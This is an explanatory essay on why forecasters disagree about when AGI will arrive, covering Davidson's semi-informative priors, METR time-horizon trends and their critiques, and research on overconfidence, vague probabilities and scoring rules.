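Economists call steam power, electricity and computers "general-purpose technologies" because almost every industry found uses for them. Their largest effects came late. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. Many owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect comparable obstacles to slow AI. Someone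 who takes their base rate from these technologies will expect decades to pass between a capable system and a transformed economy, but will have little basis for predicting when the capable system will exist.

People estimating when AGI itself will arrive can count the years in which researchers tried to build it and failed. Researchers usually date the field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gives about 70 years of failure. Such a long run suggests that success next year is unlikely, but how unlikely depends on what a reasonable person would have expected in 1956.

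Hanson roughly estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. A third jump in the growth rate of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two jumps are very few to generalise from, and they don't settle when another might come. The industrial era has lasted only two and a half centuries, compared with thousands of years of farming, but the economy has already doubled about as many times under industry as it did under farming, which was seven or eight times.

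Some people think AI is more like a new intelligent species than a technology. The obvious precedent is the arrival of humans, after which the future of gorillas depended mostly on what humans did. That comparison suggests that AGI would have large effects that are hard to reverse. But it rests on very few cases, and they can't be used to estimate when AGI will arrive.

The last comparison is with AI's own recent past. Researchers have measured the same kinds of ability in successive models for several years, and they can extrapolate the trend. This usually produces the shortest timelines of the five.

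Part of the disagreement arises because these classes apply to different questions. AI could outperform professionals at most desk work by 2030 and still take until 2060 to change most workplaces. The expert who thought of electricity and the one who followed the test results would then both be right. LEAP's AGI question is about a system's ability and cost, not how widely people use it, so an expert who gave a late date only because electricity spread slowly was answering a different question.

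### Counting failed years

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shows how much a forecast based on past failures to build AGI depends on its starting assumptions. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and is told only, once a year, how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use and whether anyone has built AGI. He asks what credence in AGI by a given year would be reasonable for this person.

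One possible answer uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every yearly chance of success from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(*n* + 2). Davidson counted 64 failed years up to 2020, which gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036.

He rejects this figure. Before any failures (*n* = 0), the rule gives a chance of 1/2, which implies even odds in 1956 of AGI within a year. The implied chance for that year is even higher, 92%, if the rule counts months instead of years.

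Davidson replaces the 1/2 with a number *f*, the chance that a reasonable person would have given to success in the first year. In the version he favours, the chance of success after *n* failures is

1/(*n* + 1/*f*)

With *f* = 1/2 this is Laplace's rule. To get the chance of success within the next *m* years, one multiplies together the yearly chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

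*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1)

Under the same method, the probability of *n* failures in a row, judged from 1956, is (1/*f* − 1)/(*n* + 1/*f* − 1). The table uses 70 failed years.

| Chance given to the first year (*f*) | Chance of AGI in the next ten years | Probability of the 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12% | 1% |
| 1/50 | 8% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 59% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 81% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 93% |
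| 1/3,000 | 0.3% | 98% |

The ten-year forecast varies almost fortyfold with *f*, even though everyone agrees about the 70 failures. The failures are strong evidence against 1/2, because they would be very surprising under that value. But they are only 1.6 times as probable under 1/1,000 as under 1/100, so they do little to settle which of those is better, even though the two forecasts differ by a factor of six. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away. In his model, anyone who gives AGI by 2036 a probability much less than 5% must hold a prior under which AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

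Davidson favours values of *f* between 1/1,000 and 1/100. He gets them by comparing AGI with reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and developments that transformed work and society. The formula therefore still has the reference class problem, because the value of *f* depends on which classes are chosen.

Given 70 years without AGI and nine years left, Clara's 1% chance of AGI by 2035 corresponds to an *f* of about 1/800. Dan's 20% cannot come from this formula, because even an *f* close to 1 gives only about 11%. If Dan is using a base rate, he must be counting something other than calendar years since 1956.

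He could be counting effort. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, and they have vastly more computing power, so a year today may involve as much effort as many early years. Davidson also tried defining a "trial" as a fixed percentage increase in researchers' total years of work, or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so many trials would fit into the years up to 2036. These were his 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

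| What counts as a trial | Low *f* | Central *f* | High *f* | High *f*, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the three kinds of trial by giving each a starting weight of 30%, and he gave 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. With some weight on a start in 2000, this produced an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and other choices he found plausible produced probabilities from 1% to 18%. He says he set the weights by intuition and that other people using the method would get different results.

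Each year's AI research builds on the last, so it is not really a series of independent trials. Davidson answers that his results don't depend on taking the trials literally. The formula amounts to a probability distribution over how much total effort AGI will need, and he argues that a different type of distribution would give similar answers with the same inputs.

A more serious limitation is that the person in isolation never sees what the AI systems can do. Davidson built the method to produce a prior, which people should then update on other evidence, as he has done himself. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) called this a strong reason to expect AGI-like automation of that research sooner. He wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than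 he had realised, and was improving faster.

### Extending a trend

Reading a forecast off a chart may seem to avoid these choices, but two people can extend the same chart to very different dates.

METR publishes the most widely discussed chart of this kind. Its staff time skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then have AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fit a curve relating its success rate to how long the tasks took people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have begun to grow faster.

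Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 1.5 hours. Reaching 8 hours, a full working day, would require log₂(8/1.5), or about 2.4, doublings. This would take 17 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 10 months if it doubles every four.

Forecasts that assume different doubling times diverge more the further they extend the trend. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January with a larger set of tasks and found three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. The last column of the table extends each trend from 12-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, or about a year of full-time work. That extension takes 7.4 doublings.

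| Start of the trend | Doubling time | From 1.5 to 8 hours | From 12 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 16 months | 4.0 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 10 months | 2.6 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 7 months | 1.8 years |

A long trend uses more data and is less sensitive to one unusual model, while a short one is better if something changed recently, such as how companies train models. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, faced this choice when she forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of 2026. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. She raised her middle estimate to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, but by March she thought even that was much too low.

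The estimated rate of progress depends on the choice of tasks as well as the dates. The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days on METR's older set of tasks and 131 days on its new set. Switching to the new set lowered the time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

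Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people seem to matter less for the doubling time than for the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for people who failed a task and for tasks that nobody had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

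Uncertainty about AI's current level of capability can shift a forecast as much as the choice of trend. Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.6 doublings apart, which is nearly 16 months of progress at METR's rate since 2023. Newer models are even harder to measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

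Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the trend. A constant doubling time means exponential growth, which METR found fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Many technologies have instead followed an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. METR does not fit one because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason to leave the ceiling out of a chart, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. Someone who expects progress to level off is probably relying on how other technologies developed or on a theory about AI.

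Growth could instead keep speeding up. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, then all future doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. No real quantity can double infinitely often, so the pattern would have to break before then, but AI could advance a long way first. Based on METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI had probably already doubled the pace of progress there. She writes that if such speed-ups compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Like the people who extend METR's exponential, she is projecting from the recent past, but she holds the acceleration constant instead of the growth rate.

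Experts also have to choose the unit in which they measure progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through most of the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which may partly explain METR's fastest trend. If ability keeps rising steadily, future doublings could take longer than that trend suggests.

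Other people doubt that METR measures the right tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. He estimates that benchmark scores imply time horizons at an 80% success rate that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the usual extrapolations suggest.

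Naam's comparison depends on converting scores from a general index of AI ability into time horizons, and four months is a short period for measuring growth. Some of the companies' research tasks may also have been impossible, an objection he addresses. But the size of the gap is not surprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR says that AI does worse on messier work. An expert who treats METR's tests as the relevant past cases will start from a different level of AI ability and project a different growth rate than one who uses office work.

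LEAP's experts disagreed in this way about FrontierMath. They all started from the latest score, but each had to decide how the trend would continue.

### What people mean by an outside view

Forecasters disagree about whether extending a trend counts as an outside view. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists what he has heard people call an outside view. Besides reference classes and trends, the list includes averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He gives a similar list for "inside view", and one well-known model of AI timelines appears on both lists.

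The term "outside view" gained its credibility from research on reference classes, but Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of its uses now involve one. Someone who says that AGI soon is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may only mean that the idea seems strange to them. He therefore recommends naming the method instead of using the term.

He also disputes the idea that forecasters must use an outside view because nobody has ever seen AGI arrive. He thinks this is backwards, because reference classes work best when there are many past cases. A defender of the outside view can reply that detailed models are also less reliable in new situations. Engineers landed people on the Moon without any earlier landings to count, but they used laws of physics that had been tested for centuries, and no theory of AI progress has a comparable record.

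Base rates can still be a useful check on people's judgement when the match is poor. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, advises people to begin with a base rate and adjust it cautiously. They then have to say which cases they counted and why they moved away from the result. Davidson's formula is useful in the same way, because someone with a 1% forecast has to consider whether AGI really looked many centuries away in 1956. The curriculum team in Israel needed such a prompt, since its best-informed member knew the base rate and hadn't thought to use it.

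Kokotajlo accepts a point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that much of what people call reference class forecasting is really analogy. A true reference class has many members that closely resemble the new case. One test is whether AI differs from the members more than they differ from one another. By that standard, electricity, the growth jumps and the arrival of humans are analogies. METR's trend meets the standard better as a forecast of the next model's score on similar tasks. Forecasting AGI from it is a bigger step, because AGI has to do every kind of desk work, not just software.

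### Ways of choosing between comparisons

Forecasters who can't pick one class can give weight to several, as Davidson did, so that their forecast doesn't depend entirely on one poor comparison. But experts who agree about what each class implies can still disagree about the weights. Suppose two experts agree that counting failed years gives a 3% chance of AGI within ten years and that extending test results gives 60%. If one puts 70% of the weight on failed years and the rest on test results, the average is 20%. If the other reverses the weights, it is 43%, more than twice as high.

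In principle, evidence should correct the weights. Davidson lowers the weight of any assumption that made the failures so far improbable. This substantially lowers the weight of Laplace's rule, but the table of failed years shows that it does little to separate 1/100 from 1/1,000. Experts who disagree about those two values would have to wait centuries for failures alone to bring their estimates together.

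Another option is to prefer whichever class has predicted best in the past. In 2009 the law professor Edward Cheng proposed a similar method for courts, which would choose between reference classes as statisticians choose between models, by rewarding fit and penalising complexity. A court can do this when valuing a house because it has thousands of sales to test against. Someone who wants to know whether changes in the world's growth rate are a good guide has only two cases. Trend extrapolation has a much longer record in AI, which supports using it to forecast the next year or two. That record gives much less support for forecasts of the next twenty years, because a trend can look reliable right up until it changes.

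Looking for past cases with the same causes at work seems more promising. Factories electrified slowly because owners had to replace buildings and machines. Electricity is a good comparison for AI's economic effects if most of AI's delay comes from similar reorganisation, but a worse one if companies can use a new model through computers they already own. For research goals, it might matter whether success depended on a few rare insights or on a steady increase in resources. A long history of failure means much less if success depended on resources, since researchers may not have had enough computing power.

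Base rates are a less independent explanation of disagreement than they first appear, because people need a view of how AI progress works before they can judge which similarities matter. Some may even settle on a forecast first and then find a reference class that supports it. A survey could test how common this is by asking experts to name their reference class before showing them its base rate, then measuring how far their forecasts move. The choice of class would be influencing their forecasts if they moved toward the base rate, but not if they switched to another class whenever the rate surprised them.

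## Different readiness to commit to a number

Two experts can hold much the same view of the evidence and still seem to disagree. Suppose Eva and Finn both think AGI by 2040 is quite possible but that the evidence is thin. Eva says "40%, most likely between 2035 and 2045". Finn says nobody can know and leaves the question blank. They differ only in how readily they turn a vague opinion into a number, but a journalist might report that Eva is confident and Finn is doubtful.

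Psychologists have long known that stated confidence is an imperfect guide to what people believe. Some of the spread in AI forecasts could therefore reflect how experts answer questions rather than what they think about AI.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student expects five correct answers on a quiz and gets three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your estimate is close to the truth.

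To see how these are related, the researchers had 82 students take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy and some very hard. Before and after each quiz, the students estimated the probability of each of the 11 possible scores, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned the most, on average, by reporting what they really thought.

On the hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points but underrated themselves compared with others. On the easy ones, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 points but overrated themselves compared with others. Moore and Healy argue that people know only roughly how they did and even less about how everyone else did, so their guesses, especially about others, stay close to what they expected beforehand.

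Overprecision didn't reverse in this way. In earlier studies, ranges that people were 90% sure of contained the truth less than half the time. The students' 90% ranges did so 73% of the time. The figure was 55% before they saw the quiz and 86% after they took it. They were most overprecise when they knew least, which is worrying for anyone forecasting AGI.

Professional experience doesn't seem to eliminate overconfidence. In one study, business managers gave ranges they were 90% confident contained the true values of quantities in their own industries. The ranges contained the true value between 38% and 58% of the time.

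### Accuracy against informativeness

One reason people give narrow ranges is that they want their answers to be useful. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked people to compare two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and told them the correct answer was 159. Ninety per cent preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the correct answer.

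An audience can tell immediately whether a forecast is informative, but it may wait years, or possibly decades for AGI, to find out whether it is accurate. An expert who wants to please listeners therefore has a reason to give a narrower range than their knowledge supports.

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) then asked 43 people to answer 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer. The ranges contained it only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median person would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. Someone who put the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million would have had to widen that range to between zero and 740 million, which would be useless to almost anyone who asked.

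Another group could choose how precisely to answer, as if a friend had asked them. Their ranges were about as wide as those of the people aiming for 95%, which suggests that people asked for a 95% range answer roughly as they would answer a friend.

The ranges were still informative because people made larger errors when they gave wider ranges, with an average correlation of 0.76 between width and error in the 95% group. An AI expert who gives a wide range is therefore probably less sure than usual, even if the truth falls outside their ranges more often than it should.

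Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory adjust how precise their answers are to balance accuracy and usefulness. This is hardest for people who know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) add that they may have no answer that is both informative enough to give and likely enough to be correct. People in that position often gave a more precise answer than their own confidence justified, though some said "don't know" when that was an option.

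Eva and Finn fit this account well. Neither can give a date for AGI that is both precise and likely to be right. Eva gives up some accuracy to say something useful, while Finn avoids choosing between accuracy and usefulness.

But wanting to be useful can't be the only cause of overprecision. Moore and Healy's students reported probabilities on a computer and were paid in a way that rewarded honesty, and they were still too sure. They did better than people in most earlier studies, but Moore and Healy admit that their theory doesn't explain the overprecision that remained.

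Overprecision can also make disagreement look larger than it is. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) proposes correcting for it by finding the middle of an intuitive range on a logarithmic scale, then increasing the distance from the middle to each end by half on that scale. On LEAP's question about AI-assisted work hours, this widens the typical expert's middle range from 9–28% to about 7–37%. The middle half of experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, so the corrected range is clearly wider than the disagreement between experts. The rule is a rough suggestion, and nobody has tested it on LEAP's answers.

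### When "50%" means "I don't know"

Some people who feel unable to give a probability write "50%" instead of leaving a blank. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys that asked about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found a suspicious spike of answers at 50. The spike vanished when people marked their answers on a visible scale instead of supplying a number. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, attribute the spike to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to mean they have no idea.

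In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People were more likely to say they didn't know after answering 50% than after giving any other number. When people said they didn't know, their numbers were also worse estimates, in that they were less closely related to their ages and illnesses.

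In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2015) found a way to identify uninformative answers without asking respondents about them. In an American survey from 1999 to 2001, people imagined investing $1,000 in a stock fund. They gave the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth in a year, then the chance that it would be worth more than each of several specified amounts. For about 70% of people, the first specified amount was no higher than the lowest value they had given. They should have answered close to 100%, so those who answered 50% were contradicting themselves. Gouret concludes that at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. At least 30% of the uninformative answers were other numbers, mostly round ones such as 25 or 40, so deleting the 50s would still leave uninformative answers in the data.

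These surveys covered the general public, and people with little education or skill with numbers were the most likely to use 50% in this way. AI experts probably do it less, but even a few such answers could make a panel's average misleading. If half a panel believes 10% and the other half writes 50% to mean "no idea", the average is 30%, which nobody on the panel believes.

### Random error that looks like overconfidence

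People also make errors when they turn a feeling of confidence into a number. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and showed that the same answers can look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how researchers group them. They explain this with a model in which people have a true judgement, but random error raises or lowers the number they report.

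Suppose an expert judges 200 claims to be 70% likely and another 200 to be 90% likely, and the claims come true at those rates. Each time the expert reports a number, though, a random error adds or subtracts 20 points, up to a maximum of 100%.

| Sound judgement | After the slip | Number of claims | Share that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 100 | 70% |
| 70% | 90% | 100 | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 100 | 90% |
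| 90% | 100% | 100 | 90% |

The expert's reports are noisy but not biased, yet they can look overconfident or underconfident depending on how a researcher selects the claims. A researcher who looks at the expert's boldest reports will see overconfidence, because only 90% of the "certain" claims and 70% of the "90%" claims come true. A researcher who starts with the claims that deserve 90% confidence will see underconfidence, because the expert's reports for them average 85%.

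Harvey (1997) objects that people who explain overconfidence this way use the word for something different from what psychologists set out to explain. The model still gives a reason to be careful with the most extreme forecasts in any survey, since random slips are most likely to have exaggerated those, though it doesn't show that all overconfidence is noise. If the panel answered again a week later, many of those who gave the most extreme forecasts would probably move toward the middle. But random slips tend to cancel out across many people, so they can't explain why one large group of experts consistently gives much higher numbers than another.

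### Rewards for sounding sure and for staying vague

An expert's audience can widen these differences. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* explains that experts may reasonably fear that the people they advise will "reward bravado or waffling over candor". Such rewards push experts either to sound surer than they are, which makes them seem knowledgeable, or to stay vague, which protects them from being proved wrong.

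Vague words can protect forecasters from being proved wrong. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, later asked the officials who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Whatever happened, most of them could have said that the report agreed with them. In an experiment with 1,202 people, readers understood probabilities more consistently as numbers than as words (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*).

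A forecaster who repeatedly gives probabilities, rather than saying "it could happen," builds up a record that other people can check. A single probability is still not much easier to refute than a vague phrase.

Without numbers, listeners may judge probability from tone. In 2005 researchers asked a group of public health experts how likely it was that a bird flu virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most said about 10%. Technology experts invited to the same meeting gave higher figures, possibly because they noticed the health experts' worry and took it to mean a high probability. A 10% chance was already alarming because the virus was expected to kill 15% of the people it infected. Similarly, if someone who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance speaks about it with great urgency, listeners may think they said 50%.

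The rewards for boldness look strongest for company leaders, who need to attract investors and staff. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* (2025) contrasts their statements with LEAP's results. Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would "probably get developed" before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029. LEAP's median answers in 2026 imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

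This contrast is weak evidence that incentives produce bold forecasts. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start a company to build it, and they may also have seen unreleased models. The comparison also sets the most quotable individuals against the middle of a panel that may include people who agree with them. And not every executive who sells AI talks it up. Marc Benioff of Salesforce compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis.

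Boldness may also help an adviser more on some questions than on others. Rude (2023) predicted that people find experts with narrow forecasts more credible when the answer seems knowable in principle. If that is right, an expert who gives an exact date for AGI would seem more credible to people who think the date can be worked out from trends than to people who think it depends on luck.

### The case against a single number

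Some experts refuse to give a number on principle. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways of making such an estimate. The first is to count past events, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never wiped out humanity, and no other set of events is similar enough to use instead. The second is to calculate from well-tested laws, as physicists do for an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The third is personal judgement, which they think produces little more than feelings expressed as numbers.

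A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because it comes mostly from events that are neither rare nor unprecedented. Someone could be good at telling 40% from 60% but bad at telling 1% from 0.01%. The second weakness would barely affect their Brier score, since reporting 1% when the true chance is 0.01% raises the expected score by only about 0.0001. People could detect the error by checking hundreds of similar forecasts, but nobody can do that with human extinction.

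In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) agrees that a single probability hides too much, but wants experts to give more numbers rather than none. He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing how a die will land, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. Probability works well for randomness, but he thinks AI risk mostly involves ignorance.

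His example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three could have anything on them. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this *belief*.
- Only two sides definitely lack one, so as many as four could have a star. He calls this 4/6 the *plausibility* of a star.
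- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a natural estimate of the probability is 1/3.

Lohn represents what an expert knows as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for an event, the evidence against it and the remaining ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the evidence for the event, and plausibility is that evidence plus the ignorance. He calculates probability as the evidence for the event divided by the total evidence for and against it, which leaves out the ignorance.

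Two experts can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons. An expert who assigns 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against and nothing to ignorance gives it a 25% probability. So does one who assigns 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 to ignorance. A little new evidence would hardly change the first expert's probability, but another 0.003 in favour would raise the second's to 57%. Lohn's three numbers also show how firmly someone holds a credence.

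He also shows how two people can agree on the evidence for a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Suppose a sceptic and a worried expert both assign 0.0005 to the evidence in favour. The sceptic assigns 0.4995 to the evidence against and 0.5 to ignorance, which gives a probability of 0.1%. The worried expert assigns 0.0015 to the evidence against and 0.998 to ignorance, which gives 25%. They would be disagreeing about whether there are good reasons to expect things to go well.

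Experts using this method must still invent numbers, and they may find belief and plausibility less familiar than probability. Combining several experts' answers is also awkward. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% sure of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If they are instead confident that no catastrophe will happen, one common rule gives about 4%. Lohn accepts that the rules for combining answers can produce strange results. He recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

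In a related approach that philosophers call imprecise probability, a person's credence is a range or a set of probabilities. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* (Straßer and Michajlova, 2023) gives the example of a conference that will definitely be partly online if there is a new wave of COVID. The chance of a wave is 70%. If there is no wave, the organisers will decide on other grounds, which outsiders don't know. The chance of a partly online conference is therefore at least 70%, and the evidence doesn't support anything more exact. Finn may feel the same way about AGI. "Somewhere between 10% and 70%" could be his whole view, in which case choosing 40% would mean reporting something he doesn't believe.

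### Whether decisions imply probabilities anyway

People who want numbers reply that refusing to give one doesn't remove the need to decide. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and prevent a possible accident that would cost $100 billion. Judged only by average cost, the rule is worth having if the chance of the accident is above 1%. An official who rejects it is acting as if the chance is lower. Decision theorists define a person's probabilities in a similar way, by the bets that person would accept. Stating the number lets other people challenge it. The article in Issues in Science and Technology concludes that experts who prefer words to numbers are putting their own preferences ahead of what decision-makers need.

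The reply is right about decisions, but rejecting the rule shows only which side of 1% the official is on, not whether they would say 0.9% or 0.0001%. And some sensible-looking choices don't match any set of probabilities. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in unknown proportions. Someone might prefer a bet on red to a bet on yellow, and also to a bet on black, because only red has known odds. Red has a chance of 1/3, so yellow and black would each need a chance below 1/3, but their chances must add up to 2/3.

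Narayanan and Kapoor could also say that governments should look for policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities. This works well for cheap measures, such as requiring companies to report accidents. It doesn't help much with an expensive policy that seems worthwhile if the probability is 10% but not if it is 0.1%, because the government then has to judge which estimate is closer to the truth.

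Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, suggests that forecasters give their exact estimate and say how easily new information could change it. A forecaster who thinks there is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan may otherwise say "10%" or "pretty unlikely", because 12% sounds absurdly exact for a guess. Eva could give 40% and say that one surprising year might take her to 20% or 60%. Finn could also give a number this way without sounding surer than he is.

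### Why caution doesn't explain very low forecasts

Giving an event a very low probability is a strong commitment, even though it can seem more cautious than giving a high one. In a structured debate about AI, sceptical forecasters typically gave a 0.12% probability of catastrophe, while concerned forecasters typically gave 20%. A forecaster who gives 0.12% is saying that the event should happen in only about one in 830 such forecasts.

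Suppose someone must report one of those two figures and wants the better expected logarithmic score, the scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes severely. If the catastrophe happens, the penalty is 6.73 for having said 0.12% and 1.61 for having said 20%. If it doesn't, the penalties are about 0.001 and 0.22. Saying 0.12% therefore costs an extra 5.12 if the catastrophe happens, while saying 20% costs an extra 0.22 if it doesn't. For someone with credence *q*, 20% is the better report if

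5.12*q* > 0.22(1 − *q*)

which is true once *q* is above about 4%.

| Actual credence | Expected penalty for saying 0.12% | Expected penalty for saying 20% | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.12% |
| 4% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.12% |
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.36 | 20% |

Under the logarithmic score, an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and wants to play safe should report 20% rather than 0.12%, although 0.12% is closer to their actual view. Under the more forgiving Brier score, the two reports have equal expected scores for an expert at about 10%. Under either rule, an expert who chooses 0.12% to get a good score must already think catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

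In practice, though, experts worry more about their reputations than about logarithmic scores. An expert who puts the risk of human extinction at 20% may look like a crank for years, whereas saying 0.12% carries no reputational risk, since no one would be alive to criticize the forecast if extinction happened. This could well lead experts to commit to low numbers in public, but that is different from being reluctant to commit to one. Experts who are unsure might also treat "nothing extraordinary happens" as the safe answer, but that requires a view about what usually happens, which is a prior or a base rate.

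Lohn's distinction suggests a better explanation of how caution could produce low numbers. An expert could take "How likely is a catastrophe?" to mean "How much evidence is there that one will happen?" Someone who assigns 0.001 to evidence for a catastrophe, 0.003 to evidence against and 0.996 to ignorance would then answer 0.1%, while a colleague with the same view would answer the intended question with 25%. An easy check would be to also ask how likely it is that *no* catastrophe will happen. An expert reporting only the strength of the evidence should again give a tiny number, 0.3% in this example, while one who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely should say about 99.9%. The sceptics in that debate probably belong to the second group, because they gave positive reasons for doubt, such as the slow pace of most sweeping changes.

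### Patterns that readiness to commit can explain

Differences in readiness to commit should affect survey results in other ways. Some people who have no idea will write 50%, and others will give a very wide range or skip the question. A panel with many members like Finn should have a spike at 50% and more blanks on the hardest questions.

When LEAP asked experts about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems, a quarter gave a probability of 50% or more for 2030. If some of them wrote exactly 50% because they had no idea, the real disagreement was smaller than it looked. For 2040, a quarter of experts were above 81% and a quarter were below 30%. Hardly anyone writes 85% or 15% to mean "I don't know", so reluctance to commit to a number is a less plausible explanation for this gap.

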